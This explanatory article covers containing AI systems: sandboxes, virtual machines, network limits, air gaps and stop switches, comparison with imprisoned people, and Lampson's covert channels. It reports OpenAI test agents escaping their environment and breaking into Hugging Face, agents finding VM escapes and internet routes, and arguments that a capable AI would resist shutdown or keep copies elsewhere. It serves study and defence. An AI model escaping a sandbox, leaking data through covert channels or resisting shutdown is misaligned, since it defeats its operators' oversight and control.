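# Containing AI systems in hardware and software, compared with the human body

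## What it means to contain an AI system

In AI safety, containment means keeping an AI system's weights, running processes, actions or information within a boundary that its operators have set. Computer scientists have worked on confining untrusted programs since the 1970s. Writers on advanced AI later called a similar idea "AI boxing". LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI risk, describes it as isolating a powerful AI so that it can interact with the world only through limited communication with a human liaison. For years this was mostly a thought experiment. Then in July 2026, AI models being tested at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that by October OpenAI had begun to train its most capable models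 without internet access.

Containing an AI system involves several different tasks, and because of what a model physically is, a measure that accomplishes one may do nothing for another.

### Weights, instances and agents

A trained language model is a file of weights, the numbers set during training. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, about as much as a cheap external hard drive holds. Anyone who can read the file can copy it, and the copy works as well as the original.

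The file does nothing while it sits on a disk. To run the model, software loads the weights into the memory of accelerators, which are chips that multiply large tables of numbers very fast. A two-terabyte model is too large for one chip, so it runs across several. Software converts the input text into numbers, and the chips combine these with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Software then picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights stay the same throughout. Each running process of this kind is called an instance. A company may run thousands of instances from the same weights at once, each with its own conversation in working memory. Shutting down an instance ends its conversation but doesn't affect the stored weights.

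*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls a model passive when it answers prompts with text and does not act on the outside world by itself. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that its outputs become actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) quotes Simon Willison's definition, "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and follows one request through the loop. A user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, builds a prompt from the request, the descriptions of the available tools and any stored information about the user, such as a home town. The model returns structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The runtime reads that text, calls the weather service, appends the result to the list of messages and passes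 the whole list back to the model, which may then select the spreadsheet tool. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps.

The model never touches the spreadsheet. It produces text, and a program turns that text into an action. People wrote the program and can rewrite it, and much of the engineering of containment happens at this step.

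### Four things to keep inside

Containing the weights means preventing anyone from stealing the file, whether a spy, an employee or the model itself acting through its tools. The think tank RAND has defined five security levels for this. The chief executive of the software company Coder points out in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that these levels concern theft from a laboratory, not whether a particular agent's sandbox will contain it.

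Containing the process means keeping the running program on the machines its operators gave it. The program cannot read the memory of other programs there or start more instances of itself elsewhere.

Containing an AI system's actions means limiting what it can do to anything outside itself. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) list the failures they most want to prevent, and nearly all affect things outside the system: making irreversible payments, deleting files, changing databases, and tampering with monitoring equipment.

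Containing the information means limiting what passes from the system to people or other programs, including what can leak through channels that nobody designed to carry it. Butler Lampson's 1973 paper on confinement is famous for describing this problem.

People in the field often say "containment" without specifying whether they mean protecting a model from unauthorized access or guarding against the model itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a definition that covers both. It describes containment measures as mostly information security, meaning control over who has access to the model, but also includes containing an agentic model when the concern is loss of control.

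An example shows how the four differ. A laboratory puts a model with no tools on a server in a locked room, with no network connection. A researcher types questions at a terminal and reads the answers. The weights stay in unless somebody takes the disk. The process stays in too, because the server isn't connected to any other machine. Without tools, the model can only put text on a screen. But information gets out with every answer, and this can't be prevented without making the server useless.

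The leak also weakens the limit on actions. If the researcher copies a program off the screen and runs it on a networked computer, the model's output affects the world through her. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, a commentary on the Hugging Face incident, concludes that a security boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. A person reading a terminal belongs inside that boundary too. LessWrong's entry names two separate challenges in boxing an AI, and good locks help only with the first, which is preventing it from interacting with the world. The second is preventing it from persuading its keeper to release it.

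A running model can also be well contained when its weights are not. If a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, a user can still run the model in a very strict sandbox on a laptop.

### The layers of isolation

Operators nest several boundaries, and each one depends on machinery further down working as it should.

The innermost layer is the tool permissions, which determine the tools that the runtime will call for the model and the arguments it will accept. They depend on something other than the model to enforce them. Agents of the kind that Pirch and colleagues studied usually also have written safety instructions in the prompt, but only the model enforces these, so later text can override them. In all four widely used agent programs that the researchers tested, the check on file access ran at the same level of privilege as the code that processed incoming text, so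 the check had no protection of its own if that code went wrong. A scoring scheme of March 2026, which TechRadar describes, rates enforcement from 0 to 4. A rule scores 1 if the program can ignore it, and 3 if it is irreversibly enforced by the kernel, the core of the operating system through which programs reach files, memory and the network.

The tools run inside a sandbox, a software environment that limits what a program can read, change and connect to. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, about the company's coding agent, gives the example of organising photos. The user lets the agent's commands read and change one folder of pictures and blocks the network so that nothing uploads them. Codex's built-in profile for coding projects also blocks the network, and it lets commands write only within the project, except to some protected settings files. But it leaves most of the machine readable,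 because compilers and other programming tools need files from all over the disk. The readable files may include some that contain passwords or access keys.

A sandbox depends on a sound kernel. Moon and Varshney mention a recently disclosed flaw in the kernel of Linux, the operating system most servers run. The flaw had existed for nearly a decade and let a program raise its own privileges. A sandbox is also only effective if programs outside it don't run or rely on files the agent leaves inside. OpenAI acknowledges this risk in its own product: an agent could alter software in the folder it may write to, and the user's editor might later run that software outside the sandbox.

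A virtual machine addresses the kernel problem by adding another kernel. It is a simulated computer with its own operating system, which separates a program from the real computer beneath it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends virtualization so that a flaw in the sandbox's kernel does not immediately expose the host's. Security then depends on the software that runs the simulation and on the chips that keep one program's memory apart from another's. Virtual machines can fail too. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings of agents that the company had set to attack its own defences.

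Network limits govern which other machines a computer may contact. Relying on them means assuming that every permitted contact is itself secure, which seems easy to get wrong. According to Business Standard, after the July incident OpenAI reduced the connections its models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Its attacking agents then gained limited forms of internet access through weaknesses in almost all of those services. The company has since patched the software and tightened the restrictions.

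An air-gapped computer has no network link of any kind to the outside world. This is a stronger condition than having no internet access, since a cluster without internet may still have links to a company's other machines. An air gap works only if no one has left a cable or radio link in place and whatever people carry in and out by hand is harmless. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks air-gapping would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and doubts that the extra security would justify the cost. OpenAI instead built a large stored copy of web content so that models can practise on web pages without touching live sites.

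Operators need a guarded building as the outermost layer of containment. Locks and guards stop a stranger from removing a disk or plugging in a cable, which would defeat most of the software controls inside. This layer depends on honest staff, which is why the definition quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes programmes against insider threats among its examples of containment.

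A guarantee's trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Even a mathematical proof has one. Moon and Varshney prove a property of the program that turns a model's outputs into actions, but they rely on ordinary auditing for the sandbox, kernel and hardware underneath. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines a sandbox for testing AI as eight components, including the system under test, the boundary, the monitors and the means of intervention. The last component is residual risk, which is whatever crosses the boundary despite the controls.

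More layers help to the extent that they fail separately. If one flaw opens both the sandbox and the network filter, the two layers protect about as well as one. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to design its networks this way, so that breaking into one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet.

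### Containment, alignment and control

Containing an AI system means limiting what it can do, whatever it is disposed to do, while alignment tries to shape those dispositions. Moon and Varshney compare containment to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which fall into place by gravity when active control is lost, so the plant's safety does not depend on the plant working properly. They argue that the safeguard should be outside the model because every method that works on the model itself, from training it to reading its reasoning, relies on some property of learned behaviour that nobody can formally verify.

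That is a good reason to use containment, but not to rely on it alone. An agent with permission to send email can send a cruel or fraudulent email without crossing any boundary, and Moon and Varshney say their method cannot guarantee truthfulness. Preventing harm within the permitted actions depends on alignment. How much developers must rely on containment or alignment depends on the model's stage of development or use. OpenAI notes that models still in development may not have completed their alignment training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* puts sandboxed environments first during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring once the company uses a model internally.

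Control is broader than either idea. It is people's ability to limit, correct or stop a system, whatever the system is disposed to do. Containment mainly limits the system. A customer-service agent on the open internet is barely contained, but its operators may still control it well if they can see what it does and switch it off. Other means of control include monitoring and requiring human approval for each action. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing used to run models) that it covers. NVIDIA warns that people who must approve every action get into the habit of approving without looking.

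Containment can also mean being able to stop the system. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes a service at OpenAI called Control Room. Every research job has an identification number, which the software that runs the models checks with Control Room before producing output for the job. Once someone orders a job to stop, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. Stopping a job this way does not restrict what an agent does before the order, so the agent may already have sent a message or deleted files. Someone also has to notice a problem before ordering the stop. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, considers detection the weak point of both containment and control, and thinks it has fallen behind what the systems can do.

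All of these measures rely on the fact that an AI system needs machines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency plan on this dependence. It uses "containment" to mean stopping an incident already under way, mainly by acting on the infrastructure that advanced AI systems need to survive and operate. The system may continue to exist, as long as it can no longer operate freely. The plan seems strong when responders know which machines matter and have authority over them, but weaker if the weights have already reached someone else's machines. A person, who has one body, has no equivalent move. This leaves open whether dependence on machines makes an AI system easier to control than a person.

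## A person in a cell and a model on a server

Many people think an AI system must be easier to control than a person, because it exists only on machines that somebody owns. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. An AI system runs only on computers.
2. Computers have owners and physical boundaries.
3. Whatever runs only on a bounded machine can act only inside that boundary.
4. So the machine's owner can control the AI system as nobody can control a free person.

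People usually make this argument more briefly in conversation. *Memetic Judo #2*, an online post that collects replies to it, describes people who don't fear a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what people want) as long as it has no body to do harm with.

### Running somewhere and acting somewhere

For practical purposes, an AI system runs only on computers. In principle someone could print out the weights of a small model and do the multiplications by hand, but this isn't a security problem. A model that drives a robot also runs on chips, either in the robot or in a data centre.

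Ownership is a less reliable basis for control, because a computer's owner may not be the person who wants to control the AI. A company that rents servers controls its software there, while the landlord controls the building. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no control over the strangers who run them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI failures might grow into catastrophes, adds that a single deployment can run across several data centres, organisations and jurisdictions. In that case, the owners can control the AI if they agree and each knows what is running on its machines.

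The argument wrongly infers where a system can act from where it runs. "Act only inside the boundary" could mean that the physical events that make up the system's running all happen inside the machine. That is true, but it just restates the claim that the system runs only there. The phrase could also mean that all the consequences of those events happen inside the machine, which is false. The conclusion depends on this second meaning, but it seems more plausible than it should because the first is true.

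A person's thinking happens inside the skull, a solid boundary with few openings, but its effects extend beyond the head. An AI has no body, but thinking can have such effects without one if other systems carry out its instructions. For example, an accountant who works from home can move her clients' money from her computer without ever meeting them. Her body contributes only some key presses, and the money would move just the same if the bank installed a program that took her instructions directly.

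*Memetic Judo #2* credits Karl von Wendt with a quicker reply to the claim that doing harm takes a body of one's own: if an AI could not change the world much without a body, neither could a human dictator, who can't invade a country on his own. This works against the claim, but it doesn't show that an AI could get anyone to obey it. A dictator has an army that already takes his orders, whereas a model on a server starts with whatever its operators have connected to it. Still, the comparison rightly shifts the question from whether an AI has a body to what it is connected to. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise treat a robotic body as one channel of influence among several, alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. They cite Toolformer, a 2023 research project that trained language models to call outside programs and use the results, and they note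 that such work shows particular kinds of tool use under test conditions. It does not show that a model could reliably run a power grid.

A weaker premise still holds: whatever runs only on a bounded machine can affect the outside only through something that crosses the boundary. So whoever controls everything that crosses the boundary controls those effects. This conclusion is still useful, but controlling everything is difficult, because it includes the researcher who reads the screen. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that containment can fail without any technical escape if operators grant broad access because it makes the system more useful.

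The original conclusion also compares a confined AI with a free person, which are unlike cases. A confined model should be compared with a prisoner, and an agent on the open internet with a free person.

### Jaeger's case that algorithms stay in the symbolic realm

Biology gives a more serious reason to think that algorithms can't get far from their machines. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) argues that organisms and algorithms have nearly opposite designs.

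An organism makes itself. A cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats, which fold and assemble in the chemical environment inside the cell. The cell maintains that environment by moving nutrients in and waste out through a membrane, using transport proteins it also makes. Each process depends on the others. Biologists call this self-manufacture autopoiesis, and Jaeger derives agency from it. An organism's basic goal is to stay alive, and that goal comes from its own organisation. An algorithm's goals, he argues, always ultimately come from a person, even when the training process makes this hard to see.

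An organism also combines the physical with the symbolic. DNA works as a code, in which particular sequences stand for particular amino acids. But the enzymes that read the code are themselves encoded in it, and they work only after folding into shape, a physical process that the genome doesn't specify. In a cell, then, the software builds the hardware that reads it. Computer engineers, by contrast, keep programs as independent as they can of the physical details of the machine, so that one machine can run any program. The model for this is Alan Turing's abstract machine of 1936, a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules.

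Jaeger adds that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and most problems are not clearly defined. An algorithm's "small world" consists of its code, its data and its computing environment, all of which somebody has already formalized.

He concludes that algorithms will stay in the symbolic realm for the foreseeable future and will rely on people to mediate their effects on the world. He therefore considers it extremely unlikely that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) will run free outside its computing environment. But he allows that, besides using electricity and taking up space, an algorithm can affect the physical world by influencing its user or, in a robot, by driving motors and other effectors. Both routes need interfaces, and he points out that the rules for these must come from outside the algorithm.

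Jaeger first posted this in July 2023. His claim holds for the tool-using agents of 2025 and 2026 if "people mediate its effects" means that people built the connection, since people wrote the program that turns a model's text into actions, but not if it means that a person decides what goes through. Once the program is running, it carries out one tool call after another with nobody watching, unless the operators have required approval. For example, nobody approved the break-in when OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026.

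Agents that write software also weaken the point about interfaces. An agent with permission to write and run programs can write the code that connects it to another service. It still relies on operating systems and network protocols that people designed, but so does every human programmer. Jaeger's list of exceptions also omits software acting on other software, which is now the ordinary case. Bank balances, medical records, delivery orders and factory controller settings are all symbols, so a system confined to the symbolic realm still has plenty to work on.

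Jaeger's claim about agency is separate, and nothing that agents did in 2026 refutes it. Even if no model sets its own goals in the way a bacterium does, an agent can still delete a database while carrying out a careless user's request. Jaeger grants that algorithms can have some autonomy, in the sense of selecting among tasks without direct human intervention. For the safety question, it is enough to use "agency" in the weaker sense that Sienicki and Sienicki give it, which is how a deployed system selects and executes actions in pursuit of a task.

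Jaeger's step from "algorithms have no agency" to "algorithms will not run loose" requires the premise that only true agents can spread beyond their makers' control. Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, are a counterexample. They have no goals of their own, yet they have been spreading beyond their makers' control since the 1980s.

### Mortal and immortal computation

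Jaeger treats the separation of software from hardware as a kind of wall, but it also allows a program to leave the machine it runs on. In 2022, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called a computation "immortal" if it can run on any suitable machine and "mortal" if it is inseparable from the particular hardware that performs it.

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, considers analog chips, whose components vary slightly from one chip to the next. A learning procedure could exploit the quirks of a single chip without anyone having an accurate description of them. The learned settings would then be useful only on that chip, and the knowledge would be lost when the chip failed. Such a machine could transfer its knowledge only by having a newer machine imitate its outputs. Hinton compares this to education, which is "a slow and painful process". Digital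 models can share knowledge more easily, because thousands of identical copies can each train on different data and then average the changes to their weights.

*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) turns the idea into a definition. A computation *c* is immortal if and only if there is a class of reference computations such that *c* is a concatenation and combination of them, and mortal otherwise. In practice, the reference class is a processor's instruction set, the fixed list of basic operations it offers, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A program specifies which of these operations to perform, in what order, and where each result goes next. Two processors that differ in size, speed and wiring can both run the program if they offer the same instruction set and have enough memory.

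Kleiner admits that this definition covers only what mortal computation is not, and he finds two ways to read Hinton's original passage. A mortal computation could be an ordinary computation whose details the programmer doesn't fully know, or the hardware could be doing something that no ordinary program does. The difference matters for containment because, on the first reading, only ignorance ties the knowledge to the chip, and someone who measured the chip well enough could copy the knowledge off it.

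A person is the standard example of the mortal kind. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) compares the loss of a mortal program to the loss of an organism's knowledge when the organism can no longer maintain itself. It also connects the idea to embodied cognition, the theory that sensing and moving with a particular body affect what a mind does. Whether or not that theory is right, nobody knows how to move a prisoner's mind out of a cell without the body.

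An AI model can outlast the server it runs on, which is very convenient for its operators. Its learned knowledge is stored in a file in a known format, so they can back it up, study a copy and replace a broken server without losing anything. But anyone else who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model too, so securing one server does not guarantee that the system is contained.

Some researchers would like to build mortal computers, whose programs can't be duplicated or moved to other machines. Ororbia and Friston accept this loss because they expect large energy savings in return. In present computers, moving data between separate memory chips and the processor takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic done on that data. A mortal computer would process data in the memory itself. Although the proposal isn't meant for containment, it would make an AI easier to contain,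 because a thief would have to carry off the chip instead of copying a file. The operators would have no backup, and the AI would be harder to study because they would have no identical copy to test.

### The two prisoners compared

| Feature | Person in a cell | Model on a server |
|---|---|---|
| What gets in | Letters and visits that the warden allows, plus whatever the prisoner sees and hears | Only data that software passes to it, though its tools may fetch text that nobody chose |
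| Memory | Grows every day, and the warden can't edit it | Operators can save a running instance's memory, wipe it or restore an earlier version |
| Repeating a situation | The prisoner remembers the last time | Operators can start again from the same state as often as they like |
| Looking inside | Brain scans reveal little about particular thoughts | Operators can read every number and understand few of them |
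| Copies | None | As many as there are suitable machines |
| Pace | Human | Often too fast for a guard to follow, but operators can pause it |
| Punishment | Loss of time, comfort, company or life | Possibly no hold at all |

The operators' greatest advantage may be that they can repeat a situation. A warden can test whether a prisoner would run through an open door only by leaving one open, and a prisoner who discovers the test will know about such tests from then on. Operators can give a model a fictional chance to escape, record what it does, restore the earlier state, change one word and try again. They can do this ten thousand times without any instance remembering the others.

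The results still need careful interpretation. Through its weights, each instance starts with everything the model learned in training, which may include a good deal about tests. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that testing can miss behaviour that appears only under other conditions of use. An assessment of a model with restricted access may also no longer apply once somebody connects the model to more powerful tools.

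Operators can read every number that makes up a model, but this helps them less than one might expect. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that developers still understand little about how their systems work. Researchers who try to explain a model's inner workings can also fall for "interpretability illusions", explanations that are plausible but wrong. Even so, operators are better placed than a warden, who couldn't read a prisoner's thoughts and would have no right to. Many of the operators' advantages come from doing things that no decent prison would do to a person, such as erasing his memory or deceiving him thousands of times to see what he does.

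Copying a model makes it harder for operators to contain, because every instance has the same weaknesses. A text that tricks one instance into misbehaving has a good chance of tricking the rest, whereas prisoners have to persuade one another before they can riot. Sienicki and Sienicki note that systems that share models, data or instructions may make correlated errors.

Hinton takes the sharing of knowledge between copies very seriously. In the abstract for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, he says that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people. This is a forecast, and the sharing he describes happens during training, not between instances in ordinary use. The mechanism can also help operators, since a correction to the weights reaches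 every copy they hold, though not copies held by others.

A guard can read a prisoner's letters about as fast as the prisoner writes them, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the volume and speed of AI decisions can exceed what people can inspect. An operator can, however, pause a model partway through its reasoning, which a warden can't do to a prisoner. Even so, an organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access and still find it hard to intervene because it has no other way to do the work, just as a prison would hesitate to put an inmate in solitary if it had come to depend on him as its only doctor.

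### Whether punishment has any hold

Prisons rely on deterrence as well as walls. Some low-security prisons have hardly any walls, and inmates stay largely because running away would add to their sentences. Deterrence works on someone who expects to be around for the penalty, wants to avoid it, and thinks he would probably be caught.

Jaeger's comparison suggests why a model might not mind being stored on a disk for ten years. A living thing has to work constantly to stay alive, so it has something to lose. An algorithm does no such work, and its operators can store, erase and reload it indefinitely without affecting its performance.

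A system without a will to live might still have a reason to avoid being shut down. Swoboda and colleagues describe the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a capable system would adopt certain intermediate goals whatever its final goal. One of these is self-preservation, because a system that no longer exists can't finish its task. The thesis is compatible with everything Jaeger says about biology. If it is right, the threat of a shutdown could give a planning system a reason to behave.

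The threat of shutdown would give a system a reason to hide its misbehaviour or prevent the shutdown, and on this reasoning Swoboda and colleagues expect it to resist. The threat might also fail to deter the system. If the system cares about completing its task, and other copies will carry on with that task, then deleting one instance matters very little to it. Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious. They say that whether continued operation has any instrumental value depends on the system and its constraints, and that it doesn't follow that every capable AI must resist.

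Developers penalise models during training, which can resemble punishment but works differently. A prison sentence gives a person a reason that he can weigh against others, while training changes how the model makes decisions, which is closer to surgery. Successful training may work better than punishment because it leaves no temptation to resist. But if training fails, the threat of more may do little to deter the model.

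The law can still deter the people around the model, because the company that owns it, the engineer who sets its permissions and the user who gives it a job all have something to lose. Fear of the consequences also helps keep a prisoner from trying to escape, but training may be the only thing that keeps a model from trying to leave its sandbox. This seems a strong reason to doubt that a model is easier to hold than a person, despite all that operators can do to it.

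### The checkpoints for intervention

Even if nobody can frighten an AI system, people may have many chances to stop it before it becomes dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of this argument from the popular debate. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised against building an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer. Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond human ability in virtually every domain, would depend on people for its energy, chips and data centres. They concluded that it would want to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice that an AI was trying to exterminate them, and then turn off the computers. By 2023 he was himself calling AI an existential risk,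 though mainly because of malicious use.

Swoboda and colleagues call the common idea the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and reconstruct it as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could come to threaten humanity only by way of several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include whether people build it, whether they give up control of the resources it needs, whether they fully automate the economy, whether they give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether they can still shut it down.
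3. At any checkpoint, people have the opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. So people can prevent existential threats from superintelligent AI by deciding well at these points.

They expect little from checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. Such a system would by definition plan and persuade better than people. It could acquire resources on its own and break into other systems. It could also prepare for a shutdown by keeping copies elsewhere or by making itself too disruptive to remove.

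They see more promise in the decision whether to build it, but only if people can recognise beforehand that a system would be dangerous and then cooperate in not building it. They doubt both conditions. Models have developed abilities that their makers did not predict, and competing companies have an incentive to play down the risks. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on such risks and employs Uuk, published a letter asking for a six-month pause, and no leading AI company joined it. This is evidence of how companies responded to one proposal at one time, but it doesn't show that they would never stop.

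A defender of the checkpoints can reply that the argument depends mostly on the definition of superintelligence. If the word covers whatever ability it takes to get past a checkpoint, then checkpoints fail by definition, and we learn nothing about them. Sienicki and Sienicki, who are not complacent about AI, treat cognitive ability as only one input to a system's effective power. They write that power as a function, F(*c*, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; η), in which *c* stands for cognitive capabilities, *a* for autonomy, *r* for access to resources, *d* for delegated authority, *k* for coordination with other systems and η for the surrounding institutions and controls. They don't claim that anyone can calculate it. A model on a server with no connections could devise a perfect bank robbery but couldn't carry it out. Several of the examples that Swoboda and colleagues give, such as trading on financial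 markets and impersonating people online, assume that somebody has already connected the system to the outside world.

The critics have a good answer to this, which is that somebody usually has connected the system, because its connections make it worth running. The argument also has a gap, since its third premise gives people an opportunity to intervene but doesn't show that they could use it. Sienicki and Sienicki say that people need enough information to recognise the problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. The word "checkpoint" also suggests that someone is in place to stop the process at a definite point. But thousands of firms will each automate a little more, without anyone deciding whether to automate the whole economy or being responsible for saying when the checkpoint has been reached.

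A superintelligence could depend on people without obeying them. Richards and his co-authors may be right that it would want to keep its suppliers alive for as long as it needed them, but von Wendt's dictator also needs farmers and doesn't take instructions from them.

Dividing the checkpoints into those before and those after superintelligence leaves out the period in between, which the evidence comes from. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not superintelligent, yet they got past a boundary their operators had meant to hold. This is evidence against expecting people to notice in time. But the operators could still cut their models' connections afterwards, so they had another checkpoint after the one they missed.

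## Lampson's confined program, 1973

Operators can cut only the connections they know about. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, explained why it is so hard to find every connection.

Computers were expensive at the time, so many people ran programs on one machine at once. Suppose one of them, the "customer" in Lampson's terms, wants to use a "service", a program that somebody else owns. Teaching notes from the University of North Carolina give the example of a program that calculates the customer's tax. It has to read her income, but she doesn't want its owner to learn the figure. Designers already knew how to stop the service from opening her other files, but Lampson wanted to stop it from passing on what she had given it. He called this the confinement problem, and defined a confined program as one that cannot transmit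 information to any program except its caller.

A leak is worse than a wrong answer in one way. A customer who gets bad results can show them to the owner when she asks for her money back, but a leak usually leaves no sign that it happened.

Lampson required his method to work on any program, including one written to steal data. He accepted that a misbehaving program might get stuck while trying to escape. The same standard suits a language model, because nobody can reliably tell from its weights how it will behave.

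### Seven leaks and three kinds of channel

Lampson lists seven ways for the service to leak a customer's data. If the service has its own memory, it can store the data and hand it over the next time its owner calls the service. It can write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory, or to a temporary file the owner reads before the job ends. It can also send a message to another program the owner is running.

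The next leak requires only permission to read files. Many systems don't let one program write to a file while another has it open. The service can therefore send a stream of bits by opening a file to signal a 1 and closing it to signal a 0. The owner's program reads each bit by trying to open the same file for writing.

The owner also has to receive a copy of the bill. In the UNC example, the true charge is $100 and the customer earns $53,000, so the service reports a bill of $100.53, which reveals the earnings in the cents. Lampson thought a strict format for bills could reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but reducing it to zero would take more far-reaching measures.

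Finally, the service can vary how much it uses the computer, and another program running at the same time will detect the resulting changes in speed.

Lampson sorted the channels into three classes. Storage channels use something the service can alter and an outside program can read, such as a file or its lock. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are ones the service has to use anyway. Covert channels, such as the load on the processor, were never meant to carry information. Millen notes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that specialists now call storage channels covert too, along with timing channels, in which the receiver learns something from how long an operation takes.

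### Four rules for confinement

Lampson began by requiring that a confined program have no memory from one call to the next. A language model can meet this condition quite easily, because its operators can erase an instance's working memory after each call. It no longer meets the condition if the product saves notes about its users or the company trains on their conversations.

Lampson's first rule, total isolation, was that a confined program makes no calls on any other program. He defined a call as any transfer of control that the confined program causes. The rule works because each of the remaining leaks depends on the program causing something outside itself that an observer could detect.

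Unfortunately the rule forbids nearly everything that a useful program does. A program that opens a file calls the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages the machine for everyone. Even a program that opens no files depends on the supervisor to move its data between memory and disk and to give it turns on the processor, and other programs can notice the effects. To obey the rule strictly, the service would more or less need a computer to itself. (Even then the machine would give off heat and radio waves, which Lampson doesn't discuss.)

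He therefore allowed calls, under a rule he named transitivity. If a confined program calls another program, the customer must either trust the second program or confine it too. Trusting it means believing that it won't leak her data or help its caller leak it. The supervisor has to be trustworthy, since nobody can confine it.

For an AI agent, the rule covers every tool and background service, including the logging and authentication services through which OpenAI's own attacking agents gained limited internet access. In Lampson's terms, OpenAI had trusted programs that were honest but not sound, and an honest program with a flaw can help a confined program as much as a dishonest one can.

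The third rule, masking, applies to channels that have to stay open. The caller determines everything that the confined program puts into them. For example, the customer works out her own bill from a published price list, so the bill can't contain anything that the service chose. Lampson points out that industrial purchasing already worked this way. The buyer sends an order with the price on it, and the seller may refuse.

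Masking can't apply to the answer that the service gives the customer, because a customer who could specify the answer in advance wouldn't need the service. Lampson had no reason to restrict the answer, since he wanted to keep the customer's secrets from everybody else. People who worry about a very persuasive AI also want to protect the customer from its answers, which his rules don't do.

The fourth rule, enforcement, makes the supervisor responsible for masking the covert channels. If the customer specifies a steady load on the processor, the supervisor has to produce it whatever the program does. It may have to slow the program down or make unnecessary disk reads. Lampson considered this straightforward in concept but possibly inefficient. For customers who could accept some leakage, he offered a less demanding alternative: limiting how much information a covert channel can carry.

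### How much a channel can carry

UNC's notes describe a simple covert channel. The service computes for a fixed interval to send a 1 and sleeps for the same interval to send a 0. A collaborating program measures the load on the machine. At one second per bit, sending eight letters of ordinary text (64 bits) takes 64 seconds.

On a busy computer, other people's programs also affect the load, so the collaborator will sometimes misread a second. Suppose this happens one time in ten. The service can repeat each bit five times and let the collaborator go with the majority, which leaves fewer than one bit in a hundred wrong. The message now takes 320 seconds. Cleverer codes waste less time, but no code can beat a limit called the channel's capacity. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the capacity in bits per unit of time as

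C = max [H(X) − H(X | Y)] / E(T)

H(X) is the receiver's uncertainty, in bits, about the next symbol before it arrives. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the receiver has seen the output, and E(T) is the average time a symbol takes. The maximum is over all choices of how often the sender uses each symbol.

Without noise, the example has a capacity of one bit per second. If the collaborator misreads one second in ten, the capacity drops to about 0.53 bits per second, and a 64-bit message takes about two minutes. At four in ten, the capacity is about 0.03 bits per second and the same message takes about 37 minutes. The capacity reaches zero only at five in ten, when the readings are no better than chance. This is why Lampson said that information will get through reliably however small the program's effect on the system, as long as the effect isn't zero.

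The formula also shows that a defender can add noise or make each symbol take longer. Both make the computer perform worse. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a database in which an update succeeds only if every user's program accepts it. A program that handles secrets can signal a 1 to a less privileged user by rejecting an update and a 0 by accepting it. To disguise the signal, the system can make all the programs reject updates at random. If there are fifteen users and each user's program rejects one update in five, the channel's capacity falls from one bit per attempt to about 0.03. But an ordinary user then has to try an update 28 times on average before it succeeds, even when nobody is sending secret signals.

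The US Department of Defense included limits on leakage in its criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the book, classifies rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many terminals of the day ran at about that speed. It treats rates below one bit per second as acceptable for most uses, and calls for a way to audit channels that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

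How well such a limit protects a secret depends on the secret's size. A two-terabyte file of weights would take about 5,000 years to leak at 100 bits per second. Millen observes that a 512-bit encryption key is probably the most valuable information on the machine, and at one bit per second it would leak in under nine minutes.

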